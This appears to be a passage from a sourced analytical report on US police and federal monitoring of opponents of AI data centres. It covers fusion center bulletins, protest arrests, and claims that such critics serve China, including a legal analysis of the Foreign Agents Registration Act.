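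There are good reasons to share warnings across the country. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had travelled to San Francisco from Texas, and local police would have had little chance of knowing about him without help. But the network also spreads news of little use to its recipients. Maryland's fusion center, MCAC, posted a story on its website, *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats against data center*, about a 22-year-old in California who was already in jail there.

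### The Philadelphia bulletin

The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center is a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. Its bulletin on data centres, apparently from December 4, 2025, went out through the national network for official use only. The Intercept published it in June 2026. The data-centre passage fills about three pages of the 13-page document, and the next section seems to come from an agency in Oregon. The Philadelphia Inquirer could not independently verify the document, according to its article *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could*. A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, declined to discuss the document but defended the center's work in general.

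The analysts wrote that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. American agencies use that label for people in the country who use or threaten violence for ideological ends without foreign direction. The analysts had "medium confidence" in the threat and acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centres in the area, but warned that three planned sites could attract protests.

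The analysts listed their sources as online news, a journal article and Homeland Security reports based on public information. They cited posts in which users of a local anti-capitalist blog and other sites talked about burning data centres down or visiting them with explosives. They also cited a Facebook meme and references to the fictional movement against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

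A post about taking explosives to a data centre deserves a closer look, even if its author is probably joking. But the analysts went well beyond such posts in predicting that extremists would "likely escalate their targeting" of data centres. They knew of no specific local plot or attack that extremists could escalate from. They also expected extremists to hack data centres for information or money in the longer term, but ordinary criminals and spies do this too, and it has little to do with opposing AI.

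The most troubling part of the bulletin is its treatment of protest. According to Sledge and Biddle, the analysts named "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from domestic violent extremists. Officers who take that phrase as written would treat lawful protest as a sign of possible terrorism. The analysts may have meant people who block a road or shout down a meeting, but the First Amendment doesn't protect all such conduct, and police can name it directly. Protest is also a poor indicator, because noisy protests take place at many contested building projects and hardly ever lead to an attack.

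Gripp said the center routinely analyses public information about threats to many kinds of target, and its assessments are not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". He would not say whether police were still monitoring discussion of data centres. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called the bulletin another attempt to "demonize community opposition".

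Philadelphia police have spoken openly about reading social media to prevent looting, illegal car meetups and shootings. A post announcing a car meetup is useful because it usually gives officers a time and place, but the bulletin included neither.

### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

In May 2026 *Wired* published Boguslaw's investigation of more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers. In the best-known passage, analysts at New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau wrote that, over the next five years, chaos caused by AI could lead to big protests and then to unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity", especially in large cities. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, *Wired* did not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public FBI or Homeland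 Security report on domestic extremism.

For the New York prediction to come true, AI must cause disorder, the disorder must lead to large protests, and some of those protests must turn into unrest and terrorism. This sequence is possible, but each step is uncertain, and an officer could not use it to tell which protests will turn violent. A city might reasonably use the prediction to plan for crowds, but it is a much weaker basis for collecting information about the people who attend.

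Other reports in the collection cover very different people. A fusion center in western Pennsylvania warned that foreign states, criminal groups and environmental extremists might all target data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Gizmodo reported that New York's analysts drew attention to the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group known for extreme beliefs about AI and for its links to several murders. Several fusion centers also tracked town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centres.

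Police may want to know that a meeting will be crowded or heated so they can send an officer to keep order. A counter-terrorism report, however, goes to people whose job is to look for terrorists, and readers who have never been to the town may assume that a meeting is in the report because something is wrong with it.

In Virginia, analysts warned that anti-government extremists who believed conspiracy theories might watch technology sites to prepare for an attack. Critics quoted in Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* objected that the behaviour listed as suspicious included taking photographs, observing security arrangements and attending demonstrations. An attacker might do all three, but so might a reporter or a resident who wants to show the planning board how close a generator is to her house.

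Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, said intelligence agencies had long treated "even simply having strong opinions" as a precursor to violence. He called suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable" because they often describe vague or innocent behaviour, in which officers can see what they expect to see.

The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates individuals who commit or intend to commit violence and criminal activity that is a federal crime or threatens national security. It had no further comment, and neither the Department of Homeland Security nor the New York bureau immediately replied. The FBI was describing whom it investigates, but much of the monitoring in these documents is not an investigation in that sense. A fusion center can read public posts and write a bulletin without opening a case against anyone. FBI rules also let agents carry out a preliminary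 "assessment" without specific evidence of a crime.

Under Floyd's definition, using an existing security apparatus on an issue new to it can count as an exceptional measure. The new label suggests that at least some offices have done this with opposition to AI. The audience that mattered was other police officers. Fusion centers already had the authority and staff to write the reports, so nobody had to persuade the public or a legislature.

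### The Capitol Police note

The US Capitol Police, who guard Congress, created an intelligence bureau after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In April 2026, the bureau wrote a note on data centres. Klippenstein reported in *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* that the bureau sent the note to fusion centers around the country even though the force "is not investigating any data center-motivated threats to Members of Congress".

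This note had a firmer basis than the Philadelphia bulletin because it followed the shooting in Indianapolis. It reasonably predicted that AI legislation would increase the danger to politicians. It quoted one user who wrote that "threatening the politicians who actually make decisions is actually logical", and another who said there were thousands more rounds where those in Indianapolis had come from. To its credit, the note also stated that neither comment was an actionable threat.

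The rest of the note shows that they had little else to report. They cited the 2021 case of Seth Pendley, who planned to blow up a data centre in Virginia and was in prison in Indiana when they wrote. They mentioned his claim that he had gone to the Capitol on January 6. They also gave a full page to threats against Altman, whom the Capitol Police do not protect.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 7

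President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 on September 25, 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), as the memorandum is titled, attributes recent political violence to organised campaigns. It does not mention AI, data centres or opposition to technology.

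The memorandum puts the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, teams of federal and local investigators led by the FBI, in charge of a national strategy against political violence. They are to investigate people who recruit or radicalise others for such violence, as well as the funders and employees of organisations that help them. The Treasury is to trace the money, and the tax authorities are to make sure no tax-exempt group is financing violence. The attorney general may recommend that the president designate a group as a "domestic terrorist organization". The memorandum also makes domestic terrorism a priority for federal grants to police.

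Opponents of data centres could fall within the memorandum's scope because of their views. It lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common motives for violent conduct, and does not tell agents to investigate everyone who holds such views. But it tells the attorney general to identify "recurrent motivations" that could help agents find and prevent potential violence. Agents looking for such motivations have to start from people's beliefs, and many people who dislike large AI companies also dislike capitalism.

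Their conduct could also bring them within the memorandum's reach. It requires the attorney general's guidance to prioritise "politically motivated terrorist acts", and the examples include trespass and civil disorder as well as assault and rioting. Trespass is one of the most common offences at peaceful sit-ins. The memorandum cannot make trespass terrorism in law, because only Congress can change the federal definition, which requires acts dangerous to human life. However, it can influence which cases agents pursue.

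There is no good evidence that the memorandum caused the monitoring of data centre opponents. Fusion centers had been writing about protesters for years before Trump signed it. On December 4, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent out instructions for carrying out the memorandum, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. The Philadelphia bulletin appears to date from the same day and used posts from the autumn, so it can hardly have been a response to those instructions. The memorandum will probably matter more for future monitoring, because it gives offices a presidential reason to look for left-wing extremism and the prospect of money for doing so. In May 2026, Trump's counter-terrorism adviser, Sebastian Gorka, published a strategy that named violent left-wing extremists among the country's top threats.

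### What an angry post can predict

Even a good indicator can be almost useless when the thing it indicates is very rare. A Gallup poll cited by Klippenstein found that seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, which would be roughly 180 million adults.

Suppose that one opponent in 1,000 posts something angry online, and that 20 opponents eventually turn violent, all of whom post something angry first. A search for angry posts would flag all 20 attackers, but it would flag 180,000 people in total, or about 9,000 for each attacker.

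In this example, the chance that a randomly chosen opponent will turn violent is 1 in 9 million before the search. Among people who post something angry, it is 1 in 9,000. Angry posts are therefore informative, because they indicate a risk a thousand times higher, but police who treated any one of these people as a future attacker would almost certainly be wrong. Spending ten minutes on each person would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 analysts working full time for a year.

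A narrower search would work much better. If police looked only for posts that mention a particular target, a weapon or a date, they might flag 900 people, including 15 of the 20 attackers. That is 60 people for each attacker found, few enough to check with some care. To find any of the other five, police would have to watch many more innocent people.

The example assumes 20 attackers, which makes the search look more accurate than it would be. The United States has had two attacks with evidence of a motive concerning AI or data centres. With two attackers, the broad search would flag 90,000 people for each one. Some attackers also post nothing.

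Defenders of monitoring can reply that reading a public post is a small intrusion, and that preventing a murder would justify many small intrusions. This is fair if an officer reads the post, finds nothing concerning and takes no further action, but much weaker if the author's name stays in a file, or if a bulletin describes a whole movement as extremist and another police force relies on it.

### Pipelines and "Cop City"

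Intelligence offices treated protesters this way long before AI data centres became controversial. Sledge and Biddle write that fusion centers warned local police about Black Lives Matter protesters and about opponents of two oil pipelines, Keystone XL and Line 3. Like a data centre, a pipeline is expensive infrastructure that the government wants and many residents oppose. Some opponents block construction and a few damage equipment, so analysts can cite real crimes in reports about the other opponents.

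The best-documented case is in Atlanta, where activists tried to stop the city from clearing a forest for a police training centre that they called "Cop City". Some of the opposition was violent. In March 2023, a group attacked the site and burned construction equipment. According to the Brennan Center (2023), the Department of Homeland Security described opponents as domestic violent extremists, and its intelligence office classed criticism of environmental damage as an extremist narrative in a report written weeks before police killed a protester in disputed circumstances.

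A letter to Congress published by the Center for Constitutional Rights (2023) adds that in December 2022 CISA called the project's opponents "militants" who formed a "violent far-left occupation". CISA would probably have a large role if the government designated AI as a separate critical infrastructure sector. CISA's record in Atlanta is better evidence for Boguslaw's fears about designation than anything in the text of the proposals.

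The federal label also appeared in criminal cases in Atlanta. On May 31, 2023, police arrested three people who ran a fund that paid protesters' bail, and the state cited the department's description of the activists as domestic violent extremists. The department denied that it had classified or designated anyone. That is true in a narrow sense, since the United States has no legal procedure for designating domestic groups as it does foreign ones. But Just Security pointed out that the department had used the phrase in a public bulletin, and that the Atlanta police had used it in arrest warrants before that. Just Security concluded that the police had most likely taken it from intelligence reports.

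Georgia later indicted 61 people under its racketeering law. In 2025 a judge threw out the racketeering charges because the attorney general had not obtained the governor's permission to bring them. By then, most of the defendants had spent two years facing long prison sentences.

These precedents weaken the idea that fear of AI explains the monitoring, because the reports used much the same language even though neither the pipelines nor the training centre had anything to do with AI. The precedents also show that a loosely worded bulletin can do harm far from the office that wrote it.

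### Arrests at public meetings

Police had arrested at least 37 people in 2026 for protesting against data centres, according to a Futurism count reported in Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (2026). Most had been peaceful and had broken what the article calls "petty rules". Police arrested one man in Indiana after he refused to identify himself for the record.

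In February, Darren Blanchard, a farmer, spoke against a proposed 225-acre data centre at a city council meeting in Claremore, Oklahoma. He went 30 seconds over the three-minute limit, and the council had him arrested. He was charged with trespassing, which carries a $200 penalty in Claremore, and pleaded not guilty. His lawyers asked for police video and records of earlier disturbances at public meetings. The city demanded $17,125.44 for them until the state attorney general's office told it to drop the fees and provide access promptly, according to 404 Media's *Oklahoma Tells City It Can't Charge $17,125.44 for a Records Request*.

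A council may limit how long people speak, provided it applies the limit regardless of their opinions. If records of earlier meetings showed that other speakers had overrun without being arrested, Blanchard would have a much better argument that the council punished him for his views.

On July 22, police in Emporia, Kansas, dragged a high school teacher, Lux Claridge, out of a city data centre meeting for clapping during a presentation. They held Claridge for eight hours on charges of disorderly conduct and interfering with a law enforcement officer. The city later dropped the case and passed the file to the county, according to 404 Media's *Charges Dropped Against Person Who Clapped at a City Data Center Meeting*. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so prosecutors can refile the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kansas town drops charges against teacher arrested for clapping during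 public hearings*.

After the arrest, the city moved its meetings online and stopped taking public comments "in the interest of public safety". It planned to restore them about six weeks after the arrest. During those weeks, no resident could address the commission in person about a project that would cover 1,000 acres.

Some cases are more serious. In Utah, officers cited residents after a physical altercation over a data centre discussion (KSL, *Residents cited after physical altercation over data center discussion in Utah County*). The 22-year-old in California whose arrest appeared on the Maryland website faces a felony charge for allegedly posting explicit threats against a developer in a Facebook group. If the allegation is true, his case is very different from those of the farmer who spoke too long and the teacher who clapped.

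None of these accounts connects an arrest with a fusion center bulletin. Local officials were enforcing their own meeting rules, sometimes unreasonably, and the charges were ordinary ones for a disturbance. This is an important difference from Atlanta, where police put the federal label in their warrants. But arrests and bulletins could reinforce each other. A trespassing arrest may appear in the next bulletin as evidence of growing disorder, and an officer who has read that bulletin may be quicker to remove someone from a meeting for clapping.

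### Extinction in the police documents

The analysts said that they wanted to protect buildings, officials and the public from violence. They did not give fear of extinction as a reason for any of this monitoring, and their stated reason would apply even if nobody believed that AI could escape human control.

The Capitol Police gave the most detailed list of grievances, and it does not mention fear of an AI takeover. They wrote that people oppose data centres because of "possible government use of AI to spy on Americans", environmental damage, rising energy costs and job losses. The Philadelphia analysts mentioned environmental and economic concerns. Their references to *Dune* come closest to fear of an AI takeover, but in the novel people revolted partly because the machines' owners had used them to enslave everyone else.

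This monitoring is linked to arguments about human extinction, if at all, through particular people. LaSota's group grew out of circles in California that worried about AI destroying humanity, so New York's analysts may have treated extreme beliefs about AI as a warning sign. But the deaths linked to the group, which included those of a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, were not attacks on AI companies. The Capitol Police had a page on Altman, whose alleged attacker wrote about "impending extinction", but Klippenstein does not say whether the page mentions this.

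Fear of extinction is therefore at most a minor motive in these documents. Published accounts quote only a small part of *Wired*'s 1,000 pages, so the unquoted reports may give it more space. Analysts could also emphasise it more in future, because the attack on Altman's home is a real example and much of the Philadelphia bulletin was based on weaker evidence.

Researchers could unintentionally lead analysts to overstate the role of fear for humanity's survival. In a summary of Lubrano's book, the counter-terrorism institute ICCT places "a particularly violent strain of extremism" among those who fear that technology endangers humanity's existence. A hurried analyst could conclude that anyone with this fear is potentially violent. The Lowy Institute warns against this inference, saying that campaigns such as Pause AI and Stop AI reflect "genuine public concern, not extremism". Even the more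 radical Anti-Tech Revolution, which wants to dismantle the technological system altogether, advocates legal and non-violent means.

### Using violence against critics

After the Indianapolis shooting, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, said that opponents' "increasingly heated and false language" had consequences. Heatmap, which reported the statement, disputed the word "false", since data centres can seriously affect the environment and the cost of living. The coalition was entitled to condemn the shooting, but it used one unidentified person's crime to criticise millions of uninvolved people, whose complaints about electricity bills are no less accurate because of it.

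Both left and right have criticised the police reports with suspicion. In the left-wing magazine Jacobin, *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) calls the extremist label a shortcut to silencing critics. In the right-wing outlet The Blaze, the column *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* accuses officials of inventing a vague threat to justify surveillance and arrests. Both go further than the evidence, because the threat is real and the documents don't show that anyone set out to silence critics. The documents do show that analysts have very low standards for what belongs in a warning about terrorism. Whatever the analysts intended, people who learn that police are reading their posts may keep quiet.

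Lubrano takes political violence against technology more seriously than most writers do, but he rejects this approach. He wants governments to break up terrorist networks and wants companies to protect their staff. But he lists fears of losing control of AI and of existential risk among the genuine concerns of many law-abiding people, and says governments should talk to these people, not treat them as extremists. He argues that people who bear the downsides of a technology deserve a say in it.

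Lubrano also objects to the American counter-terrorism strategy's focus on the far left. A search for dangerous anti-capitalists would probably have missed the attackers in Indianapolis and San Francisco, whom he does not tie to any particular ideology or network.

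## Critics of AI described as serving a foreign power

Police analysts worried that opponents of data centres might turn violent. In 2026 a growing number of American politicians accused those opponents of serving China. Republicans in Congress made the accusation in letters in June. President Trump repeated it in September and extended it to people who think AI could destroy the world. The evidence supports only a small part of the accusation. Operators in China did run a covert campaign against American data centres, but hardly anyone noticed it, and far more Americans oppose data centres than it could have persuaded.

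### From letters to presidential posts

On June 4, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues wrote to FBI director Kash Patel and the two chairs of Trump's council of science advisers. They asked for a briefing by June 18 on foreign campaigns against American AI, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. They said there was "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China explained at least part of the opposition to data centres, Portuondo (2026) reported in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*.

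The three relied on a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin, and on *Manufactured Outrage*, a report from the energy advocacy group Power The Future. Power The Future took credit for the inquiry in *House Republicans Launch Probe After PTF Exposes Foreign Anti-Data Center Campaigns*.

On June 10 Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for "a full investigation". In his letter, *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), he wrote that a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was trying to manipulate American opinion on data centres, and complained that prosecutors had charged nobody in it with failing to register as a foreign agent. Six House Republicans made a similar request on July 21 (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). One of them, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu two days later, so a legislator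 can worry about losing control of AI and also suspect that foreign money is behind some of AI's critics.

David Sacks, one of the two science advisers to whom Guthrie had written, argued that the opposition to new data centres helps China. In July, after a Chinese model topped a coding leaderboard, he complained that American officials were banning new data centres and that "this is how you lose the AI race". Klippenstein (2026) reports in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* that Sacks later said on Fox News that the wrong policies would give China "the whole ball game". His argument could be true even if every opponent acted independently, whereas Guthrie and Cotton's claim that China was partly behind the opposition needs a different kind of evidence.

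Trump combined the two claims. On September 14 he wrote of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that made only China happy, and told "Traitors" and others to "BEWARE". In another post he wrote that the "outburst" was happening only because the United States was so far ahead of other countries. On September 19 he wrote that the government would be looking for "BAD", using "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Klippenstein dates the last post to both September 10 and September 19, but its serial number, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to September 19.

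Between these posts, on September 16, the Justice Department issued a notice about unregistered foreign agents. According to Klippenstein, it warned citizens and noncitizens of "criminal liability" if they "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power" in any public activity, including demonstrations. Klippenstein's summary leaves out a condition that makes the warning much narrower. The department wrote that the legal duties apply when someone "acts in the United States as an agent" of a foreign principal or government, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). Without that condition, the phrase Klippenstein quotes could cover anyone who marches for something Beijing also wants.

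It is also unclear whether the notice had anything to do with AI. Klippenstein, Mills (2026) in *AI Critics Foreign Agents Under New DOJ Warning*, and others who wrote about it that week present it as part of a war on AI's critics, but Klippenstein acknowledges that the department identified no particular protests. The People's Forum, a left-wing organisation in New York, thought the targets were people who oppose the war with Iran and the blockade of Cuba. Its reply appears in Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026). The passages these critics quote from the notice do not give opposition to AI as the reason for it, so the main evidence for a connection is that the notice came two days after Trump's first posts.

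### Two kinds of critic in one post

In a third post on September 14, Trump wrote that people who "say AI is going to destroy the World", and that data centres "are bad for your neighborhood", are "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". He probably meant anyone who holds either opinion, since earlier that day he had described all opposition to AI and data centres as one conspiracy, but his words literally describe people who hold both.

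In this post, Trump wanted to protect America's lead in AI, and he saw people who warn of extinction as part of the threat to it. He did not use the danger to humanity to justify anything. The post is an example of the last of the four possible links between extinction arguments and security measures, in which officials treat belief in extinction risk as a warning sign. It is the clearest example of that link because Trump named the belief himself. Hegseth had mocked effective altruism when he announced the Anthropic designation, but he did not mention extinction.

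Cotton called worries about energy costs and natural resources "valid concerns" and wanted regulations to address them. He mentioned extinction only when complaining about a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a month earlier. He described two of the four panellists, including a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as "Chinese government affiliates".

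A panel with Chinese scientists is weak evidence of foreign influence on data centre policy. Anyone who wants a worldwide limit on dangerous AI has to talk to Chinese scientists, many of whom work at state universities. Such a panel also has little to do with whether a county in Ohio should rezone land for a data centre. Less than two weeks after his posts, Trump himself agreed to hold regular talks with China about AI's risks.

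People who object to a data centre in their town want different things from people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. If a company moves a planned data centre from the edge of a town to an empty desert, most of the town's objections disappear, but the move doesn't address the fears of the second group, because the same chips can train the same model in the desert. If the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful models, many people who fear extinction would be satisfied, but the town might still get its data centre, since most data centres don't train frontier models.

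Local opponents of data centres and campaigners on extinction risk are different people. The local opponents include farmers, parents and councillors of both parties, and their evidence is about things they can measure, such as noise and electricity bills. The extinction campaigners are far fewer and include AI researchers and some employees of AI companies. Their argument concerns systems that don't exist yet, so it depends much more on forecasts.

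They most clearly agree on a moratorium on building data centres, which would spare neighbourhoods and slow the growth of computing power. Sanders, who hosted the panel on existential threats, called for a national moratorium in December 2025. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Guthrie's committee, called for one in June 2026, citing public opposition and pressure on the power grid, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026).

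There is little evidence of organised cooperation beyond this shared demand, and the alliance might not last. Residents could accept an end to the moratorium once companies paid for their own power lines, whereas people who fear extinction would want proof that the AI was safe. An American moratorium might also move construction abroad, as Sacks warned, which would suit the residents but do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

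### What the law on foreign agents requires

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda, hoping that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter it, according to the law firm Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*. The act requires agents of foreign interests to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do and who pays them, but it does not ban anyone's opinions. Deliberately failing to register can bring up to five years in prison.

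Somebody has to register only if all three of these elements are present and no exemption applies:

1. There is a foreign principal. This can be a foreign government, party, company or private individual. An American who lives abroad can also count, because the act excludes US citizens only if they are domiciled in the United States.
2. The person is the principal's agent, which means acting at its "order, request, or under the direction or control", or at that of an intermediary whom the principal largely controls or funds. Agreeing with the principal is not enough. In 1982 a federal appeals court placed a "request" somewhere between a command and a plea, and thought it important whether the principal had singled out the people it asked.
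3. The agent does something that the act covers, inside the United States and for the principal. This includes trying to change American policy or public opinion about it, doing publicity work, raising or spending money, and lobbying federal officials.

The September notice also mentioned a separate criminal law, section 951 of title 18 of the US Code. It covers only agents of foreign governments and officials, and Wiley notes that cases under it usually involve spying or other clandestine work. The law does not require political activity, so it can apply to someone who secretly photographs a factory for a foreign government.

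FARA applies most clearly to a paid campaign directed from abroad. For example, a Chinese state company might hire a public relations firm in Washington to run advertisements against data centres, and approve each one. The firm would have to register under FARA because it follows a foreign principal's instructions and the advertisements are meant to change American policy. This would be so even if the advertisements were entirely true. If the same company paid staff in China to post on American social media, FARA would be much harder to apply, because the staff would not be working inside the United States.

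A group with a foreign-based donor is harder to judge. Suppose an American living in Shanghai gives $1 million to a left-wing group in New York that campaigns against data centres. The donor may count as a foreign principal simply because of where he lives, but the group is his agent only if it acts at his order or request or under his control. A gift to support whatever the group chooses to do would not normally meet that test, but a grant made on condition that it fight a data centre he had picked might. The Nation's *The DOJ Is Using "Foreign Agents" Accusations to Repress Black Liberation Organizers* describes the act as though partial foreign funding were enough. This misreads the act, because the words about funding apply to the intermediary who gives the orders.

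The group might also be exempt. In one opinion summarised in ICNL's *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits*, the Justice Department excused an American non-profit that did political work benefiting a foreign entity. The work directly advanced the non-profit's own aims, it concerned harm in the United States, and no foreign government or party directed it or stood to gain. A group opposing data centres could make a similar argument, but not if the Chinese government was giving it instructions through the donor.

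A resident does not have to register as a foreign agent for repeating a claim that Chinese media also make. If she reads that data centres raise electricity bills, checks her own bill, and complains at a council meeting, she is not acting at the request of a foreign principal. This is true even if Chinese officials welcome her complaint or she first saw the claim in a post that a Chinese operator wrote. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda.

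The danger of the notice is that a person who hears only that it is a crime to "further the propaganda or other goals" of a foreign power at a demonstration may stay at home. Meanwhile, the Justice Department was planning to loosen the Foreign Agents Registration Act's requirements for some of those it usually covers. It expected new rules to widen the exemptions that corporations and law firms rely on, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026).

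### The evidence of foreign influence

The best evidence of a Chinese campaign comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users asked, in simplified Chinese, for comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity costs. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the results on X, posing as Americans. One request was for comic strips about prices in a grid operator's capacity auction, which pays power suppliers to be available when demand is high. The hashtags included #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centres.

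OpenAI thinks the users behind the campaign probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. It found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts or changed public opinion. OpenAI depends on new data centres and would benefit if their opponents looked like dupes, so its report warrants some caution. But that interest makes its finding that the campaign had almost no effect more credible. OpenAI also called the debate "legitimate" and acknowledged that the operators were exploiting worries people already had. Their posts linked to real news stories, and OpenAI's account of the campaign includes no claims about extinction.

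The allegations about Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing organisations and media in the United States, involve far more money. According to Schaper's *American Socialists' Billionaire Sugar Daddy Is Under DOJ Investigation*, prosecutors are examining about $285 million that he reportedly sent from China through a charitable fund connected with Goldman Sachs. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the Bitcoin Policy Institute reported that outlets in his network had published articles against American data centres, some of which called them fronts in a "new Cold War on China". In a second report, the institute accused the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which it considers the network's political arm, of leading a national campaign against the AI supply chain.

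In 2023 *The New York Times* found that Singham "works closely with the Chinese government media machine" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Singham denies working at the party's direction. Cotton went further and called the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster". This is possible, but Singham is a communist who admires China and made a fortune when he sold his software consultancy, Thoughtworks, in 2017, so he could be funding these groups without direction from Beijing.

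Cotton's largest figure is the least informative. He wrote that foreign-funded charities tied to the campaign had given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, with "a significant portion" going to groups that oppose data centres. He did not separate Chinese money from other foreign money, or grants for work on data centres from grants for the groups' other work. If an environmental group spent most of a grant on forests and a little on data centres, the whole grant would count.

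The institute's other evidence is that Chinese and Russian state media criticise American data centres while their own governments build them. This is good evidence that Beijing would like American construction to slow down, but not that Beijing has slowed it. The institute also isn't neutral, since bitcoin miners use similar sites and some have moved into AI.

The accused have mostly denied the charge. Environmental groups rejected the claims in Guthrie's letter, according to Portuondo. Manolo De Los Santos, who runs the People's Forum, faced a claim at a congressional hearing that he was a Cuban agent, and replied "I am an agent of my own conscience". That reply doesn't address questions about funding, and the public would have a fair interest in knowing if a foreign donor chose an American group's campaigns.

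Defenders of the investigations can also argue that a campaign can matter without persuading millions of people. A few votes on a county board can decide whether a data centre gets built, and money for lawyers and organisers may have more effect than thousands of posts. This argument justifies enforcing disclosure rules against particular groups, but not Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's much larger claim in May that the opposition was "not organic and local", quoted in The Inquirer's *You hate data centers. They think you could be a terrorist*.

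### How many people object

The polls are hard to reconcile with Burgum's claim. A September 2025 poll for Heatmap found voters evenly divided on whether they would support a data centre near their home. Nine months later, according to The Inquirer's column, about seven in ten would strongly oppose one. Gallup's March 2026 poll had a similar result, and Mills puts the share of Americans opposed at 71%.

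The polls used different questions, so together they can't measure the trend precisely. They also don't show that seven in ten Americans oppose AI, or even data centres in general, because people who oppose a data centre nearby often support one elsewhere. But a change of about twenty points in Heatmap's results would represent tens of millions of voters, which posts that almost nobody read can't explain. Cotton described a campaign that had lasted for years, but an effective campaign of that length would probably have shifted opinion before September 2025, when voters were still evenly divided. It seems more likely that people changed their minds as companies proposed more sites near them and electricity became more expensive.

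The opposition also does not look like a left-wing network. Guthrie's Kentucky district votes heavily Republican, and local officials there have been resisting data centres, as Davidson and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*. The headline of TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-data center sentiment* attributes 55% of the opposition to Republican leadership. If that figure is even roughly right, a Marxist in Shanghai is unlikely to have organised most of these opponents.

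### Investigations and charges

By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public case in which the US government had charged someone as a foreign agent for opposing a data centre, or ordered a group to register for that reason. The nearest thing is a Manhattan federal grand jury's investigation of Singham, which Crozier (2026) reported on June 29 in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*. The grand jury has issued subpoenas for financial records. The suspected crimes are wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering, according to *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (Sen. Banks's office, 2026). None of these crimes depends on what the groups he funds think about AI. Prosecutors had announced no charges when ADN Cuba's *DOJ Reportedly Investigating Neville Roy Singham's Funding Network* appeared around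 the end of June.

Congress has issued subpoenas too. The People's Forum wrote that, a few weeks before the September notice, House Republicans had demanded internal communications and financial records from it, BreakThrough News and the Tricontinental institute. It said a State Department report on anti-war activism, not data centres, had prompted the demand. Fox News reported that legislators in both chambers were asking whether groups in Singham's network should register under FARA.

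In 2025 the Justice Department narrowed the circumstances in which it would bring criminal FARA cases, but it later became more aggressive, according to Cohen, Petersen and Burbage in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*. *FARA* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, notes that Memorandum 7 directed agencies to use the act against groups with foreign ties that engage in what the administration considers political violence or intimidation.

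Two recent indictments show what prosecutors normally look for in foreign-agent cases. In November a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian who allegedly took part in a scheme to spy on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026). The charges against him include acting as a Russian agent, stalking and identity document fraud. On December 1 another grand jury charged a Chinese citizen, whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport, with acting as an unregistered agent and making false statements. The summary in the Justice Department's *Chinese 'Businesswoman' Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) mentions neither AI nor data centres.

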